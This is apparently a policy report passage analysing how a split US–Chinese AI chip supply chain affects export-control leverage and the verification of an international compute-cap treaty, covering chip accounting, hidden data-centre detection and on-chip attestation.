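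Gulf states with money and cheap energy can bargain over the terms of chip sales. The Carnegie Endowment calls them swing states and suggests that Washington should require them to stop investing in Chinese AI and chipmaking in exchange for American chips. The Biden administration took months to help arrange one deal between Microsoft and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, and never reached a broader agreement with the country's government. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the State and Commerce Departments don't have the staff to negotiate with dozens of countries at once. Setting the same conditions for all buyers would take less work, but buyers would be more likely to accept them if China demanded something similar.

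Werbach is unsure whether AI will stay bipolar. For now, the third countries with the most power over compute are those that help make it. A Gulf state can choose between two suppliers, but the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could each stop most production of leading American chips by withholding what their companies make.

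## What a supply-chain chokepoint does for an agreement

People who think separate supply chains hurt AI agreements worry most about losing chokepoints. Their fourth premise is that enforcement needs a chokepoint the parties share. The US–Soviet treaties worked for decades without one, but a chokepoint might still help an AI agreement. Inspectors could count chips there before anyone could hide them. Suppliers could withhold chips from a country that broke the agreement, or offer them to countries that joined. A split supply chain affects each of these uses differently.

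### Counting chips at the factory

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² calculations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a group small enough to stay undeclared could not easily break the ban.

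A technical body answering to both governments would track parts from the plants that make HBM and logic dies, through testing, packaging and assembly, until the finished chips were in a declared data centre. Each government would keep a register of its chips' types, locations and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the two governments could limit yearly production so that nobody stockpiled chips for a breakout.

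Tracking parts as well as finished chips lets inspectors check one factory's figures against another's. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Suppose memory makers deliver 8 million stacks to a packaging plant, enough for a million chips. If the plant reports 950,000 finished chips and hands over 20,000 rejects, it has to explain what happened to the memory for the other 30,000. Nuclear inspectors do similar accounting with uranium and plutonium.

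Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because so few companies make the essential parts. They also expect little disruption to other chipmaking, since inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their large amounts of HBM and their circuits for multiplying matrices. But half of the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 use a cheaper memory instead of HBM. Inspectors who looked only for HBM would miss these chips, so they would also have to examine the logic dies.

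Chips are harder to follow once they leave the factory. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), Nvidia sells some chips directly to users, some to server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and some to distributors, who sell them on to many small resellers around the world. Auditors could trace a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping documents and warehouse records. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low, partly because smugglers can forge documents.

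Smugglers can also fool inspectors who visit in person. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men had allegedly filled a site with dummy servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, to replace machines already sent to China. If 5% of the servers at a site are dummies, inspectors who test 60 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one, but only if they check that the machines work. Counting chips at the factory would not prevent such fraud, but inspectors would then know how many chips they should be able to find.

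It would also cover only new chips. By the rough estimate above, the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and production in 2026 will probably add about 36 million more. Governments would have to find all of these by other means, and the number will grow each year until inspectors are in the factories.

### When China's factories have to admit inspectors

Scher and colleagues concede that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. Inspectors would therefore have to visit the chipmaker SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and XMC, and China's packaging plants, as well as the factories in Taiwan and South Korea. The notes to a nearly identical treaty article on the website If Anyone Builds It leave out the caveat about China and describe production as easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret.

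Coordinated false reporting would be a more serious problem than the extra travel. Checking one factory against another works best when the companies running them have no reason to lie for each other. To hide American-bound chips from the count, a Taiwanese foundry and South Korean memory makers would have to falsify their records in the same way. In China, a single government could order the foundry, the memory makers and the packaging plants to report matching false figures, so inspectors there would have to rely much more on their own cameras and measurements.

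Those inspectors could also learn what share of SMIC's chips fail and where new export controls would hurt it most. China would have reason to demand similar access in return, because a 3% error in counting the American-centred chain's production would hide about as much compute as China makes in a year. But Chinese inspectors at TSMC or SK Hynix might see the manufacturing methods that export controls are meant to keep from China.

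Neutral inspectors might ease this problem, and Scher and colleagues point to a precedent in Taiwan. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. It admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under an agreement with the agency and the United States. TSMC could admit chip inspectors in the same way, without requiring Beijing to recognise Taiwan's government. Beijing would still have to trust a count made by people it did not employ, in factories the American bloc depends on.

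The draft's rule against unmonitored production would rarely matter if all AI chips came from one supply chain that was already open to inspectors. If there were a second chain, the rule might force Chinese factories to stand idle while the governments argued about access, and the United States would gain from prolonging the argument.

The rule on chipmaking machines is more even-handed. Under the draft, any transfer of these machines needs the consent of both governments, even if the buyer and seller are in the same bloc. The United States could keep ASML's best machines out of China, but China could also block their sale to Intel in Arizona. The rule would formally create a shared chokepoint where none exists today, but ASML could still deliver the machines if the United States ignored a Chinese veto.

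### Cutting off a violator

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave the standard account of how states exploit chokepoints in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that global networks tend to develop a few central hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can observe what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). The state also needs laws and agencies that let it use these powers.

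One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks about international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's data to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions, which the United States had supported. It reconnected most of them in 2016 after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. Access to a hub was thus used first to punish Iran and then to reward it for an agreement.

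The same case shows that a country with influence over a chokepoint can leave an agreement and then use the chokepoint against the other side. In 2018, the United States left the nuclear deal, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Under American pressure, SWIFT then cut off Iranian banks again. Iran controlled no comparable hub that it could use to punish the United States.

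AI chips give the United States a similar advantage over China. Before the supply chain began to split, both countries depended on TSMC, ASML and South Korean memory makers, but only the United States could persuade or compel these companies to stop supplying the other. The Dutch, South Korean and Taiwanese governments could cut off American companies, but they would be very unlikely to do so to enforce a treaty on China's behalf. As the supply chain splits, the United States is therefore losing a means of enforcement that China never had. China would have to punish an American breach in some other way, such as by restricting rare earth exports.

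This weakens the fourth and fifth premises of the case against a two-bloc world. A one-sided chokepoint makes an agreement safer for the side that controls it but does nothing to reassure the other. In the earlier example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, being able to withhold supplies reduced the share of failed secret attempts that a state had to detect from 34% to 27%. Only the United States would benefit from that reduction, while China would still need to detect 34% and might also fear that the United States would cut off supplies over an unrelated dispute.

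Withholding chips also works slowly, because installed chips keep running. If 16 H100s need two years to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ calculations, a site with 81,000 H100-equivalents, such as Huawei's at Horinger, could reach it in about three and a half hours, and a limit a thousand times higher in about five months. The training run might be over before other countries discovered the breach and stopped deliveries.

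Scher and colleagues discuss the objection that leaving AI chips in use makes breakout too quick. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their draft agreement keeps both because existing AI is useful, and relies on inspectors to notice a breach and on other governments to intervene. It gathers chips into declared sites partly so that other governments could disable them if necessary, which would punish a violator much faster than an embargo.

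An embargo is more useful against a country that wants to expand over several years, because the country needs new chips both to grow and to replace old ones. It is most useful against countries with few chips and no factories. The draft agreement would deny these countries chips and chipmaking machines unless they joined, and could also bar them from renting computing power. Two suppliers can enforce such a ban only if neither sells to the countries the other has cut off, but they don't need to be able to embargo each other.

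### Offering chips as a reward

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed that the United States and its allies use their control of the chip supply chain to build a coalition whose members would regulate their most advanced AI to protect public safety. Members would also share the benefits of safe AI widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, and work together to stop non-members from undermining these commitments, partly through chip controls. The title refers to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision.

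A country could put technology supplied for peaceful purposes to another use, as India did with its Canadian reactor. It could, for example, train a dangerous AI model on chips supplied for hospitals. Suppliers could reduce this risk by renting out computing power from data centres they control, since they could then end access immediately.

O'Keefe's bargain should appeal most to countries that want AI chips and cannot make them. China is a harder case because it wants its own chip industry. The American offer of Nvidia's H200 chip is some evidence of how China might respond to chips as a reward.

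The offer followed a bad experience with a weaker chip, the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American export controls. Chinese companies bought hundreds of thousands of them. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) recounts that the Commerce Department blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. Chinese officials then told companies not to buy it, citing security concerns.

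In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20 but a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The US government required that buyers screen their own customers and that an independent US laboratory test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). Buyers also had to certify that they would not use the chips for military purposes. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* adds that sales to China could not exceed half of Nvidia's American sales, and that the US government would take 25%. By May 2026, the US had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each.

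The US approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that these included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Tencent's total is twice the reported limit, perhaps because it includes AMD chips or more than one licence. An H200 has about the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100. If most of the approved chips were H200s, they could have increased China's stock of compute by about 40%, adding roughly as much as Huawei will make in 2026.

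### How many H200s reached China

Hardly any of the approved chips arrived at first. The released records cover December 2025 to May 2026, and their entries read "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). No H200s had reached the cleared buyers by mid-May. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

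Brookings concluded prematurely in June that American companies were out of the Chinese market. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026)). By early November, several large internet companies had received about that many, and roughly 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese import approval, according to anonymous sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

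On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips from the H200's product family to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter ending on 25 October. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the US government had issued new export rules the day before.

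These figures are hard to reconcile. At $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, roughly what prices in China a year earlier imply, $2.4 billion would buy 60,000 to 80,000 H200s. That fits deliveries of about 10,000 each to several companies. But 600,000 chips would cost about $18 billion to $24 billion, so most of the Hong Kong stockpile cannot have been part of that quarter's reported sales. Nvidia or an intermediary may still have owned the chips, or the sources may have overestimated their number. Probably fewer than 100,000 H200s had legally entered mainland China by November, at most about 5% of the compute China had at the end of 2025.

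### Why Beijing held back

Brookings gives several reasons for China's reluctance. One is that officials are willing to accept worse AI for a few years to build a strong chip industry. In the early 2000s, they similarly kept Visa and Mastercard out of the domestic payments market while a Chinese network, UnionPay, developed. Another is that after the US reversed its policy on the H20 chip, they expected it to do so again. Brookings also argues that Chinese companies can manage without American chips, and that Beijing cares more about spreading AI through the economy than about having the best models.

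The claim that Chinese companies can manage without American chips is the least convincing. By the end of October, sellers in China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. AsiaOne also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia product that export controls allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion. Chinese companies clearly wanted more Nvidia chips than their government would let them import, so a reward meant to influence China has to appeal to its government as well as its companies.

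In July, Beijing reportedly made exceptions for training, telling companies they could get permission to buy a limited number of H200s, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, to train models but should prefer Chinese chips for running them. Beijing was therefore most open to foreign chips for the work that a compute cap would restrict. It would make little sense for the US to reward China for limiting training by sending it more training chips. The US could offer chips only for running models, but Beijing most wants to keep that market for its own manufacturers.

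The H200 offer is an imperfect test of *Chips for Peace* because the United States did not ask China for any AI safety commitment. According to Brookings, the aim was to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips that were good but not the best. Beijing might respond differently to chips offered as part of an agreement it wanted for other reasons. It would still have to believe that the supply would last, and Nvidia's halt less than a year after Trump's announcement makes that harder, whatever the cause.

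Renting chips abroad might suit both governments better. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's H200 allowance has to stay outside mainland China. Chips in Malaysia or Singapore would compete less directly with Huawei's sales at home, and their owners could cut off a Chinese customer at once if China broke an agreement. But renting would leave Chinese companies vulnerable to another change in American policy. Brookings mentions a recent announcement that exports to data centres abroad will need a licence if the data centres' owner is headquartered in China.

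### What leverage remains

The United States and its allies still control several things that China needs:

| Supply | Effect of withholding it | When China could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power rented abroad | Chinese customers lose access immediately | When it has enough good chips at home |
| Finished AI chips | China's compute grows more slowly, but installed chips keep running | Already for many uses, less so for advanced training |
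| High-bandwidth memory | Huawei makes fewer chips once its stockpile runs out | Production has begun, but Epoch AI expects it to stay small through 2028 |
| Advanced lithography machines | Chinese chips remain slower and more expensive to make | Probably not before 2030 |

The United States and its allies have already banned sales of HBM and the most advanced lithography machines to China. They can no longer threaten to cut off those sales, so they can use these products mainly as rewards, by lifting the bans. They could still threaten to block older lithography machines, packaging tools or rented computing power.

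HBM would probably make a better reward than lithography machines. Scher and colleagues are stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips because a factory can produce chips for many years, while chips are typically useful for only a few. A country could join an agreement, equip its factories and then leave. Memory goes into chips as it arrives, so suppliers could deliver it in instalments and stop if China broke its promises. But every chip made with that memory would add to China's compute and would have to count towards any cap.

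Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that export controls are losing their value as leverage. High demand makes smuggling profitable and controls hard to enforce. Developers are finding ways to improve AI without more computing power, as DeepSeek did by using memory more efficiently and training on artificially generated data. Countries also gain from using AI quickly and widely, which doesn't always require the largest models. The paper recommends that governments rely on several layers of control, including limits on training compute, restrictions on who can use advanced models and for what, and identity checks on customers who rent computing power.

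The point about efficiency matters most for an agreement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a country with a seventh of its rival's compute would reach any level of ability less than two years after its rival, if both devoted the same share of their compute to training and had equally good methods. Withholding chips can therefore delay a dangerous capability but cannot prevent it for long. The same trend would weaken a compute cap, because after three years a fixed limit would allow models that would have needed 27 times as much compute when the cap was set.

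Defenders of export controls can argue that better methods also help the country with more chips, so it stays ahead even as any given ability takes less computing power to achieve. After a classified briefing in April 2026, the chairmen of two House committees said that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment had strengthened America's advantage (House Intelligence Committee (2026)). Both chairmen wanted tighter controls, but critics also agree that the controls have had some effect. Chatham House accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing resources, and Brookings says these limits have left Chinese models months behind American ones.

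Avellar and Grunewald call export controls indispensable and treat smuggling as a reason to enforce them better. They also think that inspection methods developed to catch smuggling could later help monitor an international agreement. Chatham House's alternatives would need some of the same methods, because governments cannot enforce a limit on training compute or check who is renting chips without knowing where the chips are.

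Using a chokepoint may speed its loss, but this is harder to settle. The American embargo on Huawei, which began in 2019, gave the company an urgent reason to find Chinese suppliers and gave those suppliers a large customer. Four years later, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC. Huawei now says that stacking circuits will let it match the performance of TSMC's planned 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031 without the most advanced lithography machines.

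But China might have built its own chip industry anyway. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, five years before the Huawei embargo. In the UnionPay case that Brookings cites, Beijing shut out foreign companies to help a domestic one without being provoked by an American embargo. The controls probably sped up an existing policy, and China's response to the H200 suggests that relaxing them no longer slows it much.

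If China is going to replace foreign suppliers whatever the United States does, it makes little sense for the United States to save its leverage for later. A threat to withhold high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will be much weaker once the Chinese company CXMT can make enough of it, and the same may happen with lithography equipment in the 2030s. An agreement meant to last longer than that would need another means of enforcement. The United States could use its remaining leverage to get such an agreement started, for example by offering HBM in return for inspections at Chinese chip factories. Inspectors could keep counting chips there even after China no longer needed foreign HBM, as long as China had other reasons to keep the agreement.

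## Verifying compliance when each side makes its own chips

Inspectors in chip factories would know how many chips each side had made, but not where the chips ended up or what their owners did with them. Governments need to know all three to trust a compute cap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), a short guide to verification, adds that governments would also want to know what the AI systems trained on those chips can do.

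The sixth premise of the case against a two-bloc world is that neither side can see into the other's bloc. Separate supply chains conceal some things, but governments and companies would keep other things secret even if every country bought the same chips. Only the secrecy that separate supply chains add counts against a two-bloc world.

### What separate supply chains conceal

When Chinese companies bought most of their AI chips from Nvidia, an American company, the US government could demand records of how many they had ordered. Huawei's sales records are in China. Epoch AI can still estimate Huawei's output, partly from its use of foreign parts, but the estimates will probably get worse once Huawei uses only Chinese parts.

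Separation also makes it harder to know how a rival's chips work. Inspectors who know a chip's speed and power consumption can work out how much computing a data centre could do with the electricity it uses. American engineers know these figures for Nvidia's chips but have to measure or guess them for Huawei's. Huawei sells its chips commercially, though, so a foreign laboratory can get one and take it apart, as happened with the Ascend 910C. A chip that Huawei supplied only to the Chinese government would be much harder to study.

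China's compute was hard to count even with a shared supply chain. Epoch's estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China is very uncertain, while its estimate of Huawei's 2025 output nearly matches IDC's count. So outsiders seem to know more about how many chips Huawei makes than about how many American-designed chips were smuggled into China.

### What would be secret anyway

A limit on training restricts what happens inside data centres, which foreign governments could not see into even when everyone used the same chips. Nvidia could tell Washington how many chips it had sold in Beijing, but not what its customers were training on them, and Beijing knew just as little about how Nvidia chips were used in Texas.

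Some AI research is almost impossible to observe from outside, whoever makes the chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) reports that about half of the algorithmic improvements behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

Governments might notice some of this research later, because ideas that work in small experiments often fail at larger scales, and testing them there takes many more chips. Scher also estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI, which is few enough for intelligence agencies to watch the most important of them. Watching them will help less as AI systems do more of the research.

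### Three tasks for a compute cap

Most verification proposals focus on hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two of the main reasons: training leading models requires enormous computing power, and computing on that scale is detectable.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight such proposals. (A GPU is the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.) They start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under some form of control. That involves three tasks, which they call preventing escape, preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition and detecting hidden capacity. In plainer terms, governments have to stop the owners of known chips from breaking the rules, make sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and find any chips that are hidden. The table shows how many of the eight proposals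 include some of the main measures:

| Task | Measure | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Control known chips | Inspectors at data centres | 7 |
| | Verification features built into chips | 4 |
| | Re-running declared work | 3 |
| Track new chips | A register of chip locations | 7 |
| | Tracking of chip production | 6 |
| | Inspections of chip factories | 3 |
| Find hidden chips | Satellites | 6 |
| | Monitoring of electricity use | 5 |
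| | Protection for whistle-blowers | 5 |

Two of the eight, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and a plan for a global "pause button" that Koopmanschap co-wrote, include no measures for finding hidden chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten are most confident about controlling known chips. If inspectors could not tell what a data centre was doing, they could have its power cut off and check that it stayed off. Inspectors monitor each chip wherever it is, so the approach still works if governments lower the limit on training. A lower limit costs more to enforce because more sites become relevant.

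Koopmanschap and Barten's confidence about tracking new chips depends on a concentrated supply chain, which they expect to last for some years. Like Scher and colleagues, they think governments could use a few chokepoints, such as TSMC's factories, to track every new chip and halt production if tracking failed.

That argument leaves out China's own chipmakers. Their output is small, but only Beijing could halt it or open it to inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they do not address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, so their optimism about tracking new chips applies mainly to the American-centred supply chain.

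Tracking new chips also makes it easier to find hidden ones. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, governments need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. But if China's chip factories stay closed to inspectors, new chips could go missing every year, and governments would have to keep searching for as long as the agreement lasted. This is probably the biggest problem that separation creates for verification.

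### Looking for hidden data centres

The search for hidden data centres would begin with records of who owns the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million leading AI chips, of which 15.7 million, or 78%, are traced to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are listed under China and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the number of chips in any hidden data centre.

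These figures closely match the earlier estimate of about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so they may be in H100-equivalents rather than individual chips. In that case, 1.12 million is well below the roughly 2 million that China seems to have. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would explain most of the difference if they were counted under other or unknown owners.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres locates only about 15% of the 20.2 million, although it covers just the biggest and most visible sites.

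Satellites can find large data centres without help from the host country, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat. The computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but removing that much heat takes large cooling towers or chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower beside such a small building stands out.

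Koopmanschap and Barten rely on Joshua Clymer's test of software that identifies data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which used 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. They warn that one public test cannot establish a firm lower limit on the size that can be detected, and that intelligence agencies can probably do better.

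Smaller sites look more and more like ordinary buildings:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling equipment for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Electricity records have the same weakness. Data centres use power steadily day and night, but so do cold-storage warehouses, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. A government trying to hide a data centre could also generate its own power or put the site underground. Seismic sensors might pick up the vibration of underground cooling equipment, but only if they were nearby. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection if a government concealed them.

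They expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other two tasks do, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, training that takes 10,000 H100-equivalents today would take about 1,100 in two years. A violator could then use a data centre that looks like a supermarket instead of one that satellites can usually find.

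### If 1% of Huawei's chips go missing

Suppose China joins a compute cap and declares 99% of the AI chips that Huawei makes in 2026. By Epoch's estimate of Huawei's output, the undeclared 1% would be about 15,000 chips, or 8,800 H100-equivalents. A 1% gap is smaller than the 1.5% difference between Epoch's and IDC's figures for Huawei's 2025 output, and a factory could explain it as defective chips.

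An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations per second at its peak, but training uses perhaps 40% of that speed, an example figure from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). The missing chips could therefore perform about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second (8,800 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) and reach 10²⁵ calculations in about 33 days. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk.

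A cheater could use the missing chips to break a strict cap much more easily than a loose one. The chips would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ in a little over three days, but they would need nine years to reach the limit of 10²⁷ in Aguirre's proposal.

If the chips were as efficient as H100s, they would need about 8.8 megawatts, just below the 10 megawatts at which Clymer's software found every site. Chips from SMIC's older manufacturing process are probably less efficient. The site would reach 10 megawatts if they needed 14% more power than H100s for the same work, and about 13 if they needed 50% more. China's weaker technology therefore makes a secret data centre somewhat easier to find.

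China could avoid this by dividing the chips among ten sites of about 1 megawatt each. Training across several sites is slower because the chips must exchange a lot of data, but the methods are improving. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are far smaller than the leading ones, but Scher and Thiergart warn that governments may have to monitor data centres with only hundreds or low thousands of chips.

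The same percentage would matter much more on the American side. One percent of Nvidia's expected output in 2026 is 230,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10²⁵ calculations in about 30 hours. They would fill 23 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each and so be harder to hide from satellites. Beijing would still have reason to demand a more accurate count than Washington would.

### Verification that depends on trusted chips

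In principle, the AI chips could provide the evidence that inspectors need. The manufacturer stores a secret number, called a private key, inside each chip. When the chip starts, it runs its basic software only if that software has a valid digital signature, a feature called secure boot. The approved software then records which code, model and data the chip processes, and signs the record with the private key. An inspector can check the signature to confirm that the record came from that chip and that nobody has changed it.

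Licensing goes further by making the chip stop or slow down unless it regularly receives a signed permit. Ansari describes a design in which a chip without a valid licence would fall to 1% of its normal performance.

A chip could also prove roughly where it is. A server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number and returns it, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's private key, because another device could then answer in its place.

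All these methods require trusting whoever made the chip. American inspectors at a Huawei data centre would have to trust that Huawei had kept no copies of the keys and had built no secret way around secure boot. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the inherent problems of on-chip verification, especially between the United States and China. One remedy is for each company to disclose its designs, so that inspectors can take sample chips apart layer by layer and check that they match. But Huawei and Nvidia would then have to reveal some of their most valuable secrets, which makes the trade-off between transparency and security acute.

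Existing chips may not be secure enough even if both sides trust the manufacturer. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to defeat a certified Intel security component in 2020. Hardware flaws usually cannot be fixed after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Verification from outside the chips

Inspectors can learn a lot without trusting the chips. They can count them, compare serial numbers with a register and install cameras to check that nobody moves them. They can also measure a data centre's electricity use and the traffic between its computers. Baker and colleagues suggest that both governments use the same simple measuring devices, publish the designs and take apart a random sample. Companies could add such devices to existing data centres.

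These measurements are better at showing how hard the chips are working than what they are doing. A government could disguise training as inference, the running of a finished model, which often uses less of a chip's capacity. Scher and Thiergart give the example of cutting a chip's use during training from 40% to 20%, which would make it look more like inference but only double the training time. They suggest letting inspectors briefly read the code while the site does approved work, to learn what its power and network readings should look like. The inspectors would return only if later readings differed.

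Another method is to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart propose groups of about 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside. When many groups train a model together, they must repeatedly exchange corrections for all of its parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that is 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Over a connection that carries 10 megabytes per second, each exchange would take almost four hours. The same connection could carry 2,500 text answers of 4 kilobytes every second, so customers could keep using finished models.

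Better training methods might make this limit ineffective. If they reduced the data in each exchange a hundredfold, the exchange would take less than two and a half minutes. Inspectors would have to tighten the limit as methods improved, and that could interfere with legitimate uses that need more data, such as generating video.

### Re-running declared work

Inspectors can also check a developer's account of a training run by repeating parts of the run. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals and keeps the code and data for each stage. Inspectors choose some stages at random and rerun each one from its saved copy. If the result roughly matches the next saved copy, the developer probably did what it declared. If the developer misreported 1% of the stages, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

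A site that reports one training run accurately could still be hiding another, so inspectors also have to account for all the computing time at the site. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s. In a 30-day month they provide 7.2 million chip-hours, and inspectors confirm what the chips were doing for 6.9 million of those hours. At 40% of peak speed, the remaining 300,000 chip-hours would allow about 4 × 10²³ calculations. That is less than half the draft treaty's limit, but three months with the same gap would exceed it.

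Legitimate training also complicates the accounting. To save memory, chips often repeat calculations instead of storing the results, so a run that officially takes 10²⁵ calculations may take 1.5 × 10²⁵. A cheater could claim to be repeating calculations while doing secret work.

Separate supply chains make re-running harder. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so American inspectors who repeated Huawei's work on Nvidia chips might get a somewhat different model even if the declaration was honest. Baker and colleagues suggest converting the code and accepting approximate results, or running the original code on a few Huawei chips under the inspectors' control. Inspectors could check those chips by comparing their results with those of other hardware. They could also imitate Huawei's chips in software, but one expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues warned that this would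 take about 10,000 times as much computing.

Both governments also have to trust the place where inspectors repeat the work. Baker and colleagues propose dividing control of it. The inspecting government supplies and operates the computers in an inner room, and the inspected government controls everything that leaves the outer room. The inspectors can trust the result because they run the machines, and the developer can keep its model secret because only a short message, such as "pass" or "fail", gets out. For this to work in both directions, Washington would have to let Chinese inspectors run American code on hardware that China trusted.

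### Six layers and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues group verification methods into six layers, each of which could in principle detect any large violation. One layer uses security features inside the AI chips. Two use devices outside the chips, one relying on network monitors and the other on power sensors and re-running computations. The other three are whistle-blower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Only the layer inside the chips requires inspectors to trust the chips they are checking.

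The three layers that rely on people would need the least preparation. A large AI project employs many potential witnesses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. But a government that wanted to cheat would use a smaller, more carefully vetted team, and AI systems could do more of the work. Baker and colleagues are therefore unsure how well these layers would perform.

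Governments may also hesitate to use the powers a treaty gives them. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include inspections of suspicious sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows such inspections at short notice, with no right of refusal, but Scher notes that no member has ever used this power.

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of many individual methods and estimate how long each would take to develop:

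| Method | Do inspectors have to trust the AI chips? | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
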